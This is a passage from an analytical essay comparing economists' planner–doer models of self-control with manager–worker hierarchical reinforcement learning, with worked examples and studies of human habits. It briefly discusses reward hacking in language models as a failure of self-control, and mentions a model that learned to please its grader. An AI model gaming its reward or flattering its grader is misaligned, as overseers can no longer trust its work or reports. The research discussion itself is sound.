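The main objection to these models is that they may be an unnecessarily dramatic description of one person with one set of preferences. Peysakhovich says in a footnote that words such as "conflict" don't imply little people fighting inside anyone's head. But if the two selves are only a figure of speech, a simpler model might explain the same behavior.

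Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer offered one in 2001. Their model has a single person with a consistent ranking of menus, where a menu is the set of options that will be available later. If the ranking satisfies four conditions, the value of a menu A has the form

U(A) = max(u + v) − max v,

with both maxima taken over the options in A. Here u ranks the options as the person would if they could commit in advance, and v measures how tempting each one is.

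The doughnut example fits this formula exactly, without requiring a planner or a doer. Let u be the patient system's reward and v the impulsive system's reward multiplied by the cost parameter, which is 1 here. A menu with only kale is worth 1, and a menu with kale and a doughnut is worth 0. The person would choose kale from either menu but would prefer the one without the doughnut, because resisting it is unpleasant.

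In *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, Bénabou and Pycia (2002) showed that the same ranking can also come from a conflict between a planner and a doer. In their version, each spends effort to get its way, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. With the numbers above, the planner and the doer have equal amounts at stake, so each wins half the time. The person's expected value from the menu with both options is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, as before.

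This result partly supports the objection, since a person's preferences between menus can't distinguish the two accounts. But the accounts predict different behavior at lunch, where Gul and Pesendorfer's person always eats the kale and finds it a strain, while Bénabou and Pycia's eats the doughnut half the time. A model with two selves can therefore add something testable if it specifies how the conflict ends.

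The distinction could also matter to anyone trying to help. Peysakhovich simulated people with two systems and gave their choices to a standard program that infers a person's goals from behaviour, on the assumption that the person has a single, consistent reward function. The program inferred that people valued doughnuts, since those who started near one ate it. A designer who relied on this might offer a doughnut to someone who would be better off with nothing. A program based on the correct two-system model inferred that only the impulsive system valued doughnuts. The experiment doesn't show that real people have two systems, because the simulated people were designed to have them. It also treats the patient system's reward as the person's true interest, which is a judgement about what is good for people and can't be inferred from their choices.

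The planner–doer model predicts that people will pay for commitment, and many do. A standard saver with consistent preferences never pays to lose an option, because they can simply ignore it. These payments are good evidence against the standard model, but they don't specifically favour two selves, because Strotz's model and Gul and Pesendorfer's predict them too.

Another prediction is that compulsory pensions raise total saving. In the earlier example, the person has 10 units of wealth. If the state puts 2 of them into a pension that the person can't borrow against, a standard saver who wanted to save 5 would save 3 voluntarily, leaving the total unchanged. The person who finds restraint unpleasant was saving 2.56 before the pension. With the pension, the first doer can spend at most 8 units, so holding its spending to any given level takes less guilt. The planner now has the person save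 1.41 voluntarily, for a total of 3.41.

The size of this effect depends on how much harder each additional unit of restraint is than the last. If every unit were equally hard, the person in this example would reduce voluntary saving by the full 2 units, just as the standard saver does. The prediction therefore requires an assumption about willpower as well as a division into planner and doer.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Danish data support the prediction. Chetty and colleagues found in 2014 that automatic pension contributions neither displaced other saving nor increased debt. In the example, more than half of the pension replaced voluntary saving, so the effect was smaller, though making restraint harder would narrow the gap. Inertia could produce the same result. When one American company began enrolling its employees in a pension plan automatically, participation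 rose from 49% to 86%, although they were free to leave. People who seldom review their finances would leave their other saving unchanged when a pension contribution goes up, even without a conflict between planner and doer.

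## Where the two structures agree and differ

Shefrin and Thaler used agency theory to describe a person who struggles with self-control. Ahilan and Dayan, who put several workers under one manager, say their manager has to solve a principal–agent problem. In both models, the upper level is therefore the principal and the lower level is the agent.

Neither pair compares a worker with a doer. Peysakhovich comes closer by describing a planner that acts only by changing the doer's rewards, much as a manager sets its worker's rewards. The other comparisons in the table are inferences from the two models' definitions.

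| | Manager and worker | Planner and doer |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The worker | The doer |
| Who takes account of the long run | The manager, and often the worker to a lesser extent | Only the planner |
| Where the lower level's wants come from | The subgoal reward, set by the manager or a designer | The pleasure of consuming now |
| What it costs to change those wants | No task reward, though the worker may need more training | Utility, because restraint is unpleasant |
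| Whether the lower level's satisfaction counts for the upper level | No | Yes, and in the original model nothing else does |
| What commitment means | The manager keeps the same subgoal for several steps | A rule removes some of the doer's options |

### Who acts and who looks ahead

In both models, the upper level affects the world only through the lower one. But a worker is usually a single network that continues from one subgoal to the next, so it can learn from the results of its earlier choices. Thaler and Shefrin give every period its own doer, which no longer exists when the later consequences of its choices arrive.

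Short-sightedness didn't cause the failure at the locked door, although the second row looks like a close match, especially for FeUdal Networks, where the worker had a smaller discount factor than the manager. The worker at the locked door had a discount factor of 0.9, but it would skip the key with any discount factor between 0 and 1. With 0.99, for example, arriving by the direct route would be worth 0.970 to it and arriving by way of the key 0.951.

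This matters for attempts to explain misbehaviour in AI systems as poor self-control. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) approaches reward hacking through a theory from criminology, in which low self-control means pursuing quick and easy gratification with little regard for later consequences. Economists measure the same tendency by the rate k at which a delayed reward loses value. In the usual formula, a reward D days away is worth its size divided by 1 + kD. Choosing $54 today over $55 in 117 days requires a k of only about 0.00016, while choosing $11 today over $30 in a week requires a k of about 0.25.

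An engineer sets a conventional worker's discount factor, but researchers have to measure a language model's discount rate, k. The paper recommends testing whether k stays the same when the question is framed differently. If k changes, low self-control is a temporary state of the model, not a lasting trait. Even a reliable k wouldn't explain why a worker missed the purpose of its subgoal, because a patient worker can miss it too.

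### Wants, and what it costs to change them

A feudal worker wants only what its manager rewards, while a doer enjoys consuming before the planner has done anything.

Changing the worker's reward doesn't reduce the manager's, because the training method doesn't subtract the subgoal reward from the task reward. The change mainly takes computing time and the experience the worker needs to learn its new target. In the planner–doer model, by contrast, guilt lowers the doer's utility, and the planner's welfare falls with it. *A Nash-Type Fictitious Game Framework to Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control Problems* (2019) describes a later planner–doer game by Cui, Li and Shi that makes this explicit. The planner adds a penalty to each doer's preferences, and the total penalty it expects also changes its own preferences.

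The planner bears this loss because its objective is the doers' satisfaction. It can therefore exert too much control, by making today's doer lose more satisfaction than later doers gain. A manager can't make this mistake, because its return is the same whether the worker received a reward of 0.729 or nothing along the way. Inter-Level Cooperation is an exception, because it trains the manager partly on the worker's reward.

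### Whom a commitment binds

In Ahilan and Dayan's first experiment, the system did better when the manager had to commit to its subgoals. A listener can move among coloured landmarks but isn't told which one is the target, while a speaker is told the target but can't move. They made the speaker the manager and rewarded the listener for approaching whichever landmark the speaker named. The manager had to repeat each subgoal for 8 steps of a 25-step episode. When it could choose again at every step, the system did no better than MADDPG, a method that trains both programs on a shared reward. Repeating each subgoal just once improved the results greatly.

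Repeating the same landmark helps because an untrained manager keeps switching between landmarks, and a worker can't learn to reach a target that keeps changing. This kind of commitment restricts the manager, whereas in the planner–doer model the planner commits by imposing a rule on the doer, because it expects the doer to want something else later.

Some rules hold even though nobody enforces them. Ainslie, who studies conflicts between a person's present and future motives, explains that people treat each choice as a test case for similar choices later. Suppose k is 1, so that a reward D days away is worth its size divided by 1 + D. A reward of 10 today then beats a reward of 18 tomorrow, which is worth 9. But if the person expects to make the same choice on each of the next two days, the three smaller rewards are together worth 18.3 and the three larger ones 19.5, which gives the person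 a reason to wait. A manager that repeats a subgoal doesn't need this reasoning, because its program doesn't let it choose again until the time is up.

### The locked door with a doer

Now a doer takes the worker's place. It must take one of the two routes to the door and loses 1 point per move, so it loses 4 points on the direct route and 6 on the route past the key. Opening the door is worth 10 points to the planner but nothing to the doer, because the benefit comes later. For simplicity, the doer chooses the whole route in a single decision.

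Explaining the key to the doer does not change its choice, because the doer may know that the door is locked and still prefer to lose 4 points rather than 6.

In Peysakhovich's model, the planner can overrule the doer at a control cost of ψ times what the doer gives up. Here the doer gives up 2 points by taking the route past the key, so that route is worth 10 − 2ψ to the planner, while the direct route is worth 0. The planner therefore overrules the doer only if ψ is at most 5. If ψ is 3, doing so leaves the planner with 4 points, but if ψ is 6, it would leave the planner with −2, so the planner lets the doer take the direct route to the locked door.

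The planner might instead pay a price p in advance to have the direct route closed. The doer then has only one route and nothing to resist, so the planner gets 10 − p. The planner prefers this rule if p is less than both 2ψ, which makes it better than control, and 10, which makes it better than giving up. It would therefore pay up to 6 when ψ = 3, but only up to 10, not 16, when ψ = 8, because it can always give up and leave the door locked.

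If the worker also lost a point per move, the manager could get it to fetch the key by adding a bonus of more than 2 for arriving with the key. With a bonus of 3, the worker would get −3 by way of the key and −4 by the direct route. The bonus isn't deducted from the manager's reward, so the manager would receive the full 10 and the conflict would be gone.

Better specification therefore fixes the worker's failure but not the doer's. The original worker fully achieved its subgoal, so adding the key to that subgoal is enough. The doer still dislikes the longer walk after the planner has stated exactly what it wants, so the planner must either outweigh that dislike or remove the choice. More patience would fix only the doer's failure. If the doer gave the later reward of 10 a weight above 0.2, it would fetch the key without any control, while the original worker would still skip it.

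This result depends on the assumption that restraint causes some loss even when it succeeds. If the planner could attach guilt only to the direct route, slightly more than 2 points of guilt would be enough to make the doer take the other route. The doer would then never feel the guilt, so control would cause no loss, just as with the manager's bonus.

### Workers with costs or horizons of their own

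Some learning systems fall between the two columns of the table. In another of Ahilan and Dayan's experiments, three workers must cover three green landmarks and ignore three blue ones, but only the manager can see the colours. The workers are large and lose reward when they collide. Only the workers receive these penalties, so the manager doesn't control all of their reward. Ahilan and Dayan note that reward hiding is therefore incomplete.

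The worker is like the doer in one small respect. It might stay away from its target if another worker was in the way, even though the manager would prefer it to push through. The manager can't raise the reward for a risky target, because the reward formula is fixed and the manager chooses only which landmark to name.

The experiment gave little sign of conflict between the manager's aims and its workers' costs. The workers covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG's agents and collided less than a quarter as often. Avoiding collisions probably helped them cover targets, because workers that collide take longer to reach them. The results therefore don't show how well a manager copes when its aims and its workers' costs seriously conflict. Ahilan and Dayan suggest using principal–agent theory to study this.

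A worker can also resemble the doer by having a shorter horizon than its manager. Suppose the worker at the locked door receives the full task reward of 10 as well as its subgoal reward, but the task reward arrives some time after it opens the door. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worker fetches the key if the delay is at most 35 moves, but goes straight to the door if the delay is 36 moves. A manager with a discount factor of 0.99 would still value that task reward at about 6.6.

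Both levels now optimize for the same reward, but its discounted value justifies the wait for only one of them, much like the patient and impulsive systems in Peysakhovich's model. This is the closest a worker comes to a failure of self-control. The remedy still differs, because an engineer can raise the worker's discount factor or the manager can add the key to the subgoal, and neither change reduces the task reward.

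Economists have also given the doer some concern for the future. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, found that models with a completely short-sighted doer are too sensitive to the timing of decisions. If the doer cares only about the current period, it doesn't mind giving up a doughnut in the next one, however short the periods are. Adding a brief period in which nothing happens would then make self-control effortless. Making the doer care a little about what comes next removes this excess sensitivity.

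### When the upper level has to pay

In a *principal–agent Markov decision process*, the upper level pays for incentives out of its own reward. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that the usual way of adjusting a program's rewards gives designers unrealistic freedom and overlooks the cost of intervening. They contrast free and paid incentives but don't apply the contrast to planners and doers.

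Each step of the process has the same order:

1. The principal observes the state and offers a contract, which lists a payment b(o) for every possible outcome o.
2. The agent sees the contract and chooses an action a, which may be costly to it.
3. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, and makes the payment.
4. The process moves to a new state, which depends on the outcome.

In state s, the two receive

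agent: r(s, a) + b(o)

principal: rₚ(s, o) − b(o)

where r is the agent's own reward, usually negative because actions are costly, and rₚ is what the outcome is worth to the principal. Payments can't be negative, so the principal can't fine the agent.

In one example, the agent chooses between two actions. The first costs the agent 0.8 and leads to a good outcome 90% of the time. The second is free and leads to the good outcome 10% of the time. The good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. Without a contract, the agent takes the free action and the principal gets 0.16 on average.

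If this is the last step, the cheapest contract that gets the agent to choose the costly action pays 1 for the good outcome. The costly action then gives the agent 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 on average, and the free action also gives it 0.1. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so it takes the costly action and the principal keeps 0.5 on average. If the principal could see the action, it could pay 0.8 for the costly one and keep 0.6. A manager whose rewards cost it nothing would keep the whole 1.4.

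If the principal mistakenly paid 0.99 instead of 1, the agent would switch to the free action, and the principal's average would fall from 0.5 to 0.06. Ivanov and colleagues therefore consider adding small extra payments, which they call nudging.

At the locked door, a principal would have to pay the agent slightly more than 2 to fetch the key, leaving the principal with almost 8. A planner with ψ = 1 would be left with 8. The agent receives the principal's payment, but nobody receives what the planner loses through control.

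The main theoretical result is a method for finding an equilibrium. It starts with any set of contracts, works out the agent's best response, then works out the principal's best contracts given that response, and repeats. If the process lasts T steps, the method needs at most T + 1 rounds. The first round makes the choices at the end of the process correct, and each further round corrects the choices at least one step further back. In the resulting equilibrium, the principal's contract is the best one in every state, so the principal never relies on a threat it wouldn't want to carry out.

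They tested a learned version on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a 7-by-7 grid. Each player gets 1 point for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so the total is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone. Selfish players take them anyway, but an outside principal learned to pay them not to, and achieved the best possible total with payments of just over 30% of the players' combined reward. When new players learned from scratch under the same principal, they followed its recommendations in 80–90% of states and the total stayed close to the best. Spending the same budget as a fixed share of the combined reward worked much less well, because the payments were too large in some states and too small in others.

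The principal in the Coin Game also resembles a planner because it aims to increase the players' rewards. Its secondary aim is to keep payments low.

In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a similar model, in which the payment depends on the next state. Their method works backwards from the last step. For each action, it finds the cheapest contract that would make the agent choose that action, then selects the action that leaves the principal with the most after payment. They show that this is computationally practical when the principal knows how the environment works.

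Their agent looks as far ahead as the principal, which makes it harder to direct. It may choose a worse action now to reach a state where it can expect a surplus, such as the 0.1 in the example above. A cost that only the lower level bears is therefore enough to create a conflict between the two levels, even if the lower level isn't short-sighted.

### A planner that has to learn about its doer

Thaler and Shefrin's planner knows what its doer will do. In *Learning Self-Control* (Ali, 2011), the planner learns this from experience, as a manager learns about its worker. In one of Ali's examples, a person chooses a restaurant before knowing what they will feel like eating. One restaurant serves only fish, which is healthier. The other also serves steak, which is sometimes the better choice, but the doer orders it too often. The planner finds out how strong the temptation is only by booking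 the second restaurant.

In Ali's mathematical version, an activity such as exercise has a benefit b and a cost s, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 each day. The planner wants the person to exercise whenever s is less than b, but the doer exercises only when s is less than θb, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures self-control. Each day, before the cost is known, the planner either commits the person to exercising or leaves the choice to the doer.

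When b = 0.75, commitment is worth 0.250 a day on average. Leaving the choice open is worth 0.278 if the doer is strong (θ = 0.9), but only 0.211 if it is weak (θ = 0.5). The planner should therefore leave the choice open for a strong doer but commit if the doer is weak. If the planner considers only the next day, it should leave the choice open when it is at least 58% sure that the doer is strong.

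Suppose the doer is strong and the planner starts 70% sure of this. A strong doer still skips exercise on about a third of days, and a weak one on well over half. After a single missed day, the planner is only 55% sure, so it commits the person to exercising. The person then exercises every day because they have to, so the planner never finds out that the commitment was unnecessary.

A more patient planner tolerates more missed days for the sake of learning, but it can still give up too early unless it is perfectly patient. If it instead trusts a weak doer too much, it keeps seeing missed days until it changes its mind. In the long run, Ali's planner can therefore trust its doer too little but not too much.

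Ahilan and Dayan expected a similar problem in their manager. Early in training, it would undervalue subgoals that its workers hadn't yet learned to meet, and it might then stop setting them. Training the workers first improved the results. Without subgoal tests, Levy and colleagues' managers had no record of failures and overvalued subgoals that their workers couldn't meet. The direction of the error depends on whether the manager lacks evidence of its workers' successes or their failures.

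Ali's remedy is partial commitment. The planner could pay a deposit each day and get a refund if the person exercises. With the weak doer, the right refund is 0.375. The doer then exercises whenever s is below 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75, just as the planner wants. This happens on three days in four, so the average refund is 0.281 a day, and a deposit of the same size makes the scheme cost nothing on average. The planner's average payoff rises to 0.281, the most it could get even from a doer with perfect self-control. Because the doer still has a choice, the planner also keeps learning about the doer.

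The deposit comes close to the bonus that a manager can give its worker without giving anything up, although someone outside has to hold the money and Ali assumes that the planner is risk-neutral. A planner can therefore sometimes control the doer with little loss to itself. But the deposit outweighs the doer's reluctance without removing it, and stating the goal more clearly would not have outweighed it.

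Ali's main theorem gives a condition under which the planner eventually does as well as if it had known the doer's self-control from the start. The condition is that the planner has commitments that fully bind the doers who need binding but leave some freedom to those who don't. Savings accounts that people can't draw on meet this condition because they set a minimum but let people save more. If the condition fails, a planner with certain starting beliefs may never learn enough.

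Ali calls the doer "not a strategic actor" because it doesn't consider how its behaviour today will affect what the planner allows tomorrow. It resembles a simple worker in this respect, but the strength of its self-control never changes, whereas a worker's abilities improve with practice.

### Goals that one self sets for another

A manager directs its worker by setting a target, and people do something similar when they decide to run five miles. Suvorov and van de Ven (2008), in *Goal Setting as a Self-Regulation Mechanism*, explain how a goal can influence behaviour when nobody else rewards the person for meeting it. Their model has a series of selves instead of a planner and a doer. The first self sets the goal, the second decides whether to make an effort at cost c, and a reward v arrives later. The second self weights the later reward by β < 1, so without a goal it works only if βv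 ≥ c.

The goal matters because people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. A self that expected to work and then doesn't gains the effort it saved but loses the reward it was expecting. If η is the weight of such gains and λ is how many times more heavily losses count, the second self keeps to the goal when

β ≥ (c/v) × (1 + η)/(1 + ηλ).

For example, let the effort be worth −6 and the reward 10, with β = 0.5, η = 1 and λ = 2. Without a goal, working is worth −6 + 5 = −1 and resting is worth 0, so the person rests. With the goal of working, resting gives a gain of 6 and a loss of 2 × 5 = 10, for a total of −4. Working is still worth −1, so the person now works.

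The person meets the goal, so they never feel the loss. The threat of that loss lets the first self change what the second self wants to do without reducing anyone's utility, much as a manager does with a subgoal reward. The planner in the locked-door example had no such threat available.

But the goal works only if the person can believe they will keep to it. In the example, this requires β to be at least 0.4, since a more impatient person couldn't expect to follow through. A goal of resting would also be stable here, because someone who expected to rest would count the effort as a loss. Neither restriction applies to a manager, which can set any subgoal and attach any reward to it.

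Very impatient people can add a treat for finishing the job. With β = 0.37, the goal fails on its own but works with a treat that gives 2.7 units of pleasure now and takes away about 4.9 later. The treat has to be a net loss from the first self's point of view. If the later loss were smaller, the second self would take the treat whether or not it had done the job, so the treat wouldn't be an incentive. At this level of impatience, self-control again involves a real loss, as in the planner–doer model.

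When a person doesn't know how hard a task will be, a flexible goal also sometimes leaves them with less than they had hoped for. To avoid this disappointment, they may choose a rigid goal, such as always working, even on days when the reward isn't worth the effort.

Suvorov and van de Ven also compare short-term goals with a single distant one. In their example, a person must complete two units of work over two periods. The short-term goals require one unit in each period, while the distant goal lets the person postpone both units if the first period is hard. Short-term goals are better if the second period will be just as hard, because postponing the work doesn't help. The distant goal can be better if an easy period always follows a hard one. A manager uses nearby subgoals for a different reason, mainly to make its worker's task easier to learn.

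### Can a worker be in conflict with its manager?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can treat something as having beliefs and desires if this helps us predict what it will do. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* takes a similar approach to systems with at least two layers, where it is useful to think of both as agents. Kulveit's layers are a whole and its parts, such as a company and its departments, and the whole need not be the more powerful of the two, but the same test can apply to a manager and its worker. It offers a practical way to address the objection that a worker has no wants, and so can't be in conflict with anyone, because training only adjusts a network until it earns more reward.

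The worker at the locked door counts as an agent, but only barely, because "it wants to reach the door quickly" correctly predicts that it will ignore the key. The manager also counts as one, because it chooses subgoals that have led to reward. But two agents needn't be in conflict. Once the manager adds the key to the subgoal and the worker has learned the new task, the worker no longer prefers the direct route. The doer in the planner–doer model, by contrast, would still prefer its direct route after that route was closed.

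The objection is therefore right that this worker has no lasting conflict with its manager, but its reason is wrong. The worker does have wants in Kulveit's practical sense, but none that persist when the manager changes the worker's reward. Ahilan and Dayan's workers do have a persistent want, because they dislike collisions whatever target they receive. A language-model worker that had learned to please its grader, as the late version of o3 had, might also have one.

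A stricter test, under which only a full agent can be in conflict, would exclude the doer as well as the worker. Ali's doer is a fixed response to temptation and makes no plans. The basic model in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) has a long-run and a short-run self, but it is consistent with Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions, so a single person with one ranking of menus could make the same choices.

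One reader replied to Kulveit that a group of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind. The reader thought the idea was more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists and was of little use. The reader also expected it to be a poor model of the first generally intelligent AI systems, whose components would differ in ability but would not be agents. Kulveit expected these systems to be composite in much the same way as a human mind.

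This criticism is stronger against the planner–doer model. In most manager–worker systems, engineers build two policies with separate rewards and can inspect each one. Treating the policies separately also explains otherwise puzzling results, such as the tennis robot that got worse as its worker got faster. Nobody can inspect a person's planner and doer, so the case for separating them depends on how well the model predicts behaviour.

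Another reader warned that a theory that gives agents and their parts the same rules may fail, because small and large systems often follow different laws. Kulveit wants such a theory, in which every level is the same kind of object and one level can gain at another's expense. The levels in Dayan and Hinton's hierarchy are the same kind of object, because every level between the top and the bottom is both a manager and a worker. But no level can gain at another's expense, because the workers have no aims of their own. In the planner–doer model, either level can gain at the other's expense, but the levels are of different kinds, because the planner never consumes and the doer never plans.

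## What human and animal behaviour shows

Someone who has decided to stop eating popcorn at the cinema may still eat it, either because they want it so badly that they give in or because they keep reaching for it absent-mindedly while watching the film. Giving in looks like a doer following its own wants, while absent-minded reaching looks more like a worker carrying out a routine that no longer serves its purpose.

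### Lapses of choice and lapses of execution

*The Addict in Us all* (Dill and Holton, 2014) divides the path from thought to action into three stages: judging what would be best, choosing a goal, and carrying it out.

Temptation interferes with both judgment and choice. In one study, people in treatment for heroin addiction put a value on an extra dose of their substitute medicine, which they would receive five days later. Those who were craving it valued it at about $60, and those who had just taken that day's dose valued it at about $35. Even a person who judges correctly may still choose the drink or the drug, which is a lapse of choice.

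Habit interferes with carrying out the goal. A driver on the way to a restaurant turns towards the office because that is the usual turn. This is a lapse of execution, since the driver doesn't want to go to the office. Habits can also be tied to one movement. In another study, cinema-goers no longer ate popcorn out of habit when they had to use the hand they didn't usually eat with.

A lapse of choice resembles the doer's failure, because the competing want is still there after the person has settled on a goal. In a lapse of execution, the part that acts has no competing want, and neither did the worker at the locked door. But that worker carried out the subgoal its manager had set, whereas the driver never meant to go to the office. A worker still following an old subgoal would be closer to the driver's case.

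Dill and Holton report that noticing a habit is often enough to stop it, while a craving keeps its force even after the person notices it. The two can also occur together, as when a recovering addict turns by habit into the street where the dealers are and only then feels the craving.

In experiments, rats given amphetamines, which raise dopamine levels in the brain, work much harder for something even if it gives them no pleasure. Thaler and Shefrin's doer pursues the utility of consuming now, so it wouldn't work for something it didn't enjoy. If addicts resemble these rats, a want that doesn't depend on enjoyment partly drives them.

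Dill and Holton also argue that self-control is a separate system, so people don't automatically act on their strongest desire. Some of their evidence is *ego depletion*, the finding that people do worse on a self-control task just after doing another. According to *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* (2025), some researchers now consider this effect small or even negligible, though its originators stand by it. Other evidence supports the difference between craving and habit.

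### A habit two key presses long

If habits are routines that a higher level launches, one habitual action should lead to the next. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) tested this in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* with fifteen people, who each played 270 rounds of a simple game.

Each round had two stages. The player first pressed a left or right key, and one of two slot machines appeared. Each key led to its usual machine 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. The player then pressed left or right again and either won money or didn't. Each key on each machine paid out with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2. These probabilities had a one-in-seven chance of being redrawn each round, so players had to keep searching for the best keys.

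The first press in a round can show whether a player is thinking ahead. Suppose the left key usually leads to the red machine, but this time it leads to the blue one, which pays out. In the next round, a goal-directed player should press right, which usually leads to the blue machine. A player acting from habit should press left again, because pressing left came before the win. The players did some of both. They tended to repeat a first press that had led to a win, but more so when it had led to its usual machine.

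Two theories can explain this mixture. In the flat theory, a goal-directed system and a habit system work side by side, and a third mechanism sets how much each contributes at every step. In the hierarchical theory, the goal-directed system chooses among single presses and ready-made sequences such as "left, then right". Once it starts a sequence, the presses follow without a new decision.

The flat and hierarchical theories make different predictions about a player's second press. Suppose a player presses left, then right on the red machine, and wins. In the next round the player presses left again, but the blue machine appears. According to the flat theory, the second press should depend on what the player has learned about the blue machine. According to the hierarchical theory, if the player is repeating the whole sequence, they should press right whichever machine appears.

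Dezfouli and Balleine therefore looked at rounds in which the machine differed from the one in the previous round. Players tended to repeat their second press if they had won the previous round and had repeated their first press. Neither condition had a significant effect without the other. If players had carried over a good opinion of the key they had won with from one machine to the other, a win alone should have made them more likely to repeat the second press.

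Reaction times fitted this pattern too. After a win and a repeated first press, players made the second press faster when it completed the old sequence than when it departed from it. There was no such difference after a loss, so the effort of switching keys can't explain the slower presses. When Dezfouli and Balleine sorted the rounds by all three measures, players repeated the second press only when they had won the previous round, made the same first press and responded within 0.44 seconds.

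Finally, Dezfouli and Balleine fitted eight models of each type to all the choices, taking account of every earlier round, not just the last one. The comparison favoured the hierarchical models with a probability of about 99%. The hierarchical models did worse without the link between launching a sequence and making its second press.

The result is good evidence for a hierarchy, but the lower level isn't quite a worker. A worker checks the state before each action, so it would choose its second press to suit the blue machine. Dezfouli and Balleine point out that a hierarchy with such a lower level would predict much the same second press as the flat theory does, and the data contradict that prediction. In the sequences they propose, each action follows the last without a check of the state. The player who presses "right" on the wrong machine still resembles the worker at the locked door in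 one way, because the routine ignores the one fact that matters and the player doesn't want to press "right" for its own sake.

The experiment doesn't show how people learn the value of a whole sequence. It also doesn't rule out a flat habit system running in parallel, though the data can be explained without one. According to Dezfouli and Balleine, the goal-directed system can interrupt a sequence if it works out the right action quickly enough.

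### When a sequence competes with a better choice

In *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023) question whether the original two-stage task is well suited to forming habits, because its payouts keep changing. The same doubt applies to Dezfouli and Balleine's version.

They used a task with fixed payouts instead. Over two days, 100 people pressed whichever of four keys matched a lit box on the screen, with 600 milliseconds for each press. In half of the blocks, the boxes lit up in a repeating sequence of twelve, but the participants weren't told this. Two boxes paid out 80% of the time and the other two 20%. In about 15% of trials, two boxes lit up together and the participant had to choose the better one.

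On the second day, participants chose the better box 84.0% of the time in blocks without a sequence. This rose to 90.7% when the sequence led to the better box and fell to 68.1% when it led to the worse one. The sequence most affected the choices of the participants it had sped up most.

These are almost purely lapses of execution, because the participants knew which boxes were better and the worse one offered no pleasure to make up for the lost money. But participants followed the sequence 64% of the time when both boxes were bad and only half the time, as they would by chance, when both were good. Frölich and colleagues found this surprising, and it doesn't fit a habit that has the same influence on every choice.

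Practice may matter more than reward in building such sequences. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) modelled habits as sequences and found that they grew stronger through repetition alone. If so, a person could acquire a habit just by doing something often, whereas a worker learns what earns its subgoal reward.

*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) comes closer to testing the role of hierarchy directly. Participants chose an overall plan and then carried it out over several decisions, and long training made their behaviour more habitual. Without the hierarchical structure, the effect was less reliable but didn't disappear. Making participants remember which plan was appropriate, instead of showing them, also tended to bring out habits, though this result was not robust. A hierarchy may therefore make lapses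 of execution more likely without being necessary for them.

### Do people plan with subgoals?

A fixed sequence of key presses has no subgoal because it doesn't define a state to reach. Botvinick and Weinstein (2014), in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, ask whether people also use the richer kind of routine that Sutton and colleagues called an option. In Botvinick and Weinstein's version, each option has its own goal and a *pseudo-reward*, or subgoal reward, for reaching it.

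Researchers infer that people probably plan by jumping from one subgoal to the next. This requires a summary of each routine that predicts how it will end, how long it will take and how pleasant or unpleasant it will be. Someone planning to buy cinema tickets online, for example, doesn't have to imagine each click to predict that they will probably get them. In simulations of a four-room maze, a planner with such summaries for walking to the doorways needed far fewer imagined steps than one that simulated every move. Its advantage became decisive when each planning step carried a 10% risk that the planner would lose its place. Human memory is prone to similar lapses.

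Only part of the evidence concerns subgoals. The clearest comes from Solway and colleagues. They had people make deliveries in a virtual town with two neighbourhoods joined by a single crossroads. When asked to name one place on their route, participants overwhelmingly chose the crossroads. When asked to list the whole route in any order, they generally named the crossroads first, even if they would pass other places before it. Wiener and Mallot gave people two routes of equal length through a virtual landscape with marked regions. People preferred the route that crossed one boundary over the one that crossed two, which suggests that they first planned which regions to pass through.

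Brain imaging provides evidence of something like a subgoal reward. Two studies found signals of *prediction errors*, the differences between expected and actual results, for subgoals as well as for the overall goal. A worker learning from its own reward would need the subgoal signal.

Botvinick and Weinstein also discuss evidence about action sequences, including work by Dezfouli and Balleine. In an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues, rats learned to perform several actions in a row for food. When the rats had eaten their fill of that food, they immediately performed the sequence less. Botvinick and Weinstein caution that this has more than one explanation, but it is what one would expect if a goal-directed system launches the sequence only while the food is valued.

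### Self-control as a skill

A decision to resist temptation leaves open how to do it. *The skill of self-control* (Bermúdez, 2021) describes a man named Tom who is saving for a house and sees a rare wine on sale. Tom pictures the new home, then looks at his shopping list, then phones his husband, who tells him to leave the bottle. His intention to save money didn't specify any of these steps. The *guidance problem*, as Bermúdez calls it, is how a person turns such a coarse intention into the fine control that the moment requires.

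One account of self-control draws on theories of skilled movement. A driver with a general intention, such as reaching a town, forms more detailed ones along the way, such as moving into the exit lane. Automatic processes then control the steering. In self-control, the detailed intention is a strategy, such as looking away, and automatic processes direct attention accordingly.

Information also travels upwards. Automatic processes estimate what a strategy will cost and what it will achieve, and a person experiences the expected cost as a feeling of effort. If the effort grows, the person can change strategy. Control costs only reduce utility in the planner–doer model, but in people they also help to guide control. Dayan and Hinton's managers similarly received a measure of the effort a worker had spent.

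The details of a self-control strategy can greatly affect how well it works. In Walter Mischel's experiments, young children could eat one treat, often a marshmallow, at once or wait for two. Children told to think about its chewy sweetness waited less than five minutes on average. Those told to see it as a fluffy cloud waited 13 minutes, and those told to imagine it was only a picture waited 17.

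Picturing a cloud probably helped these children by making the marshmallow less tempting. That would be a way of changing the doer's wants, and perhaps a gentler one than guilt. The more detailed instruction seems to have helped them differently from the way adding the key helped the worker, because the children already knew what they were waiting for.

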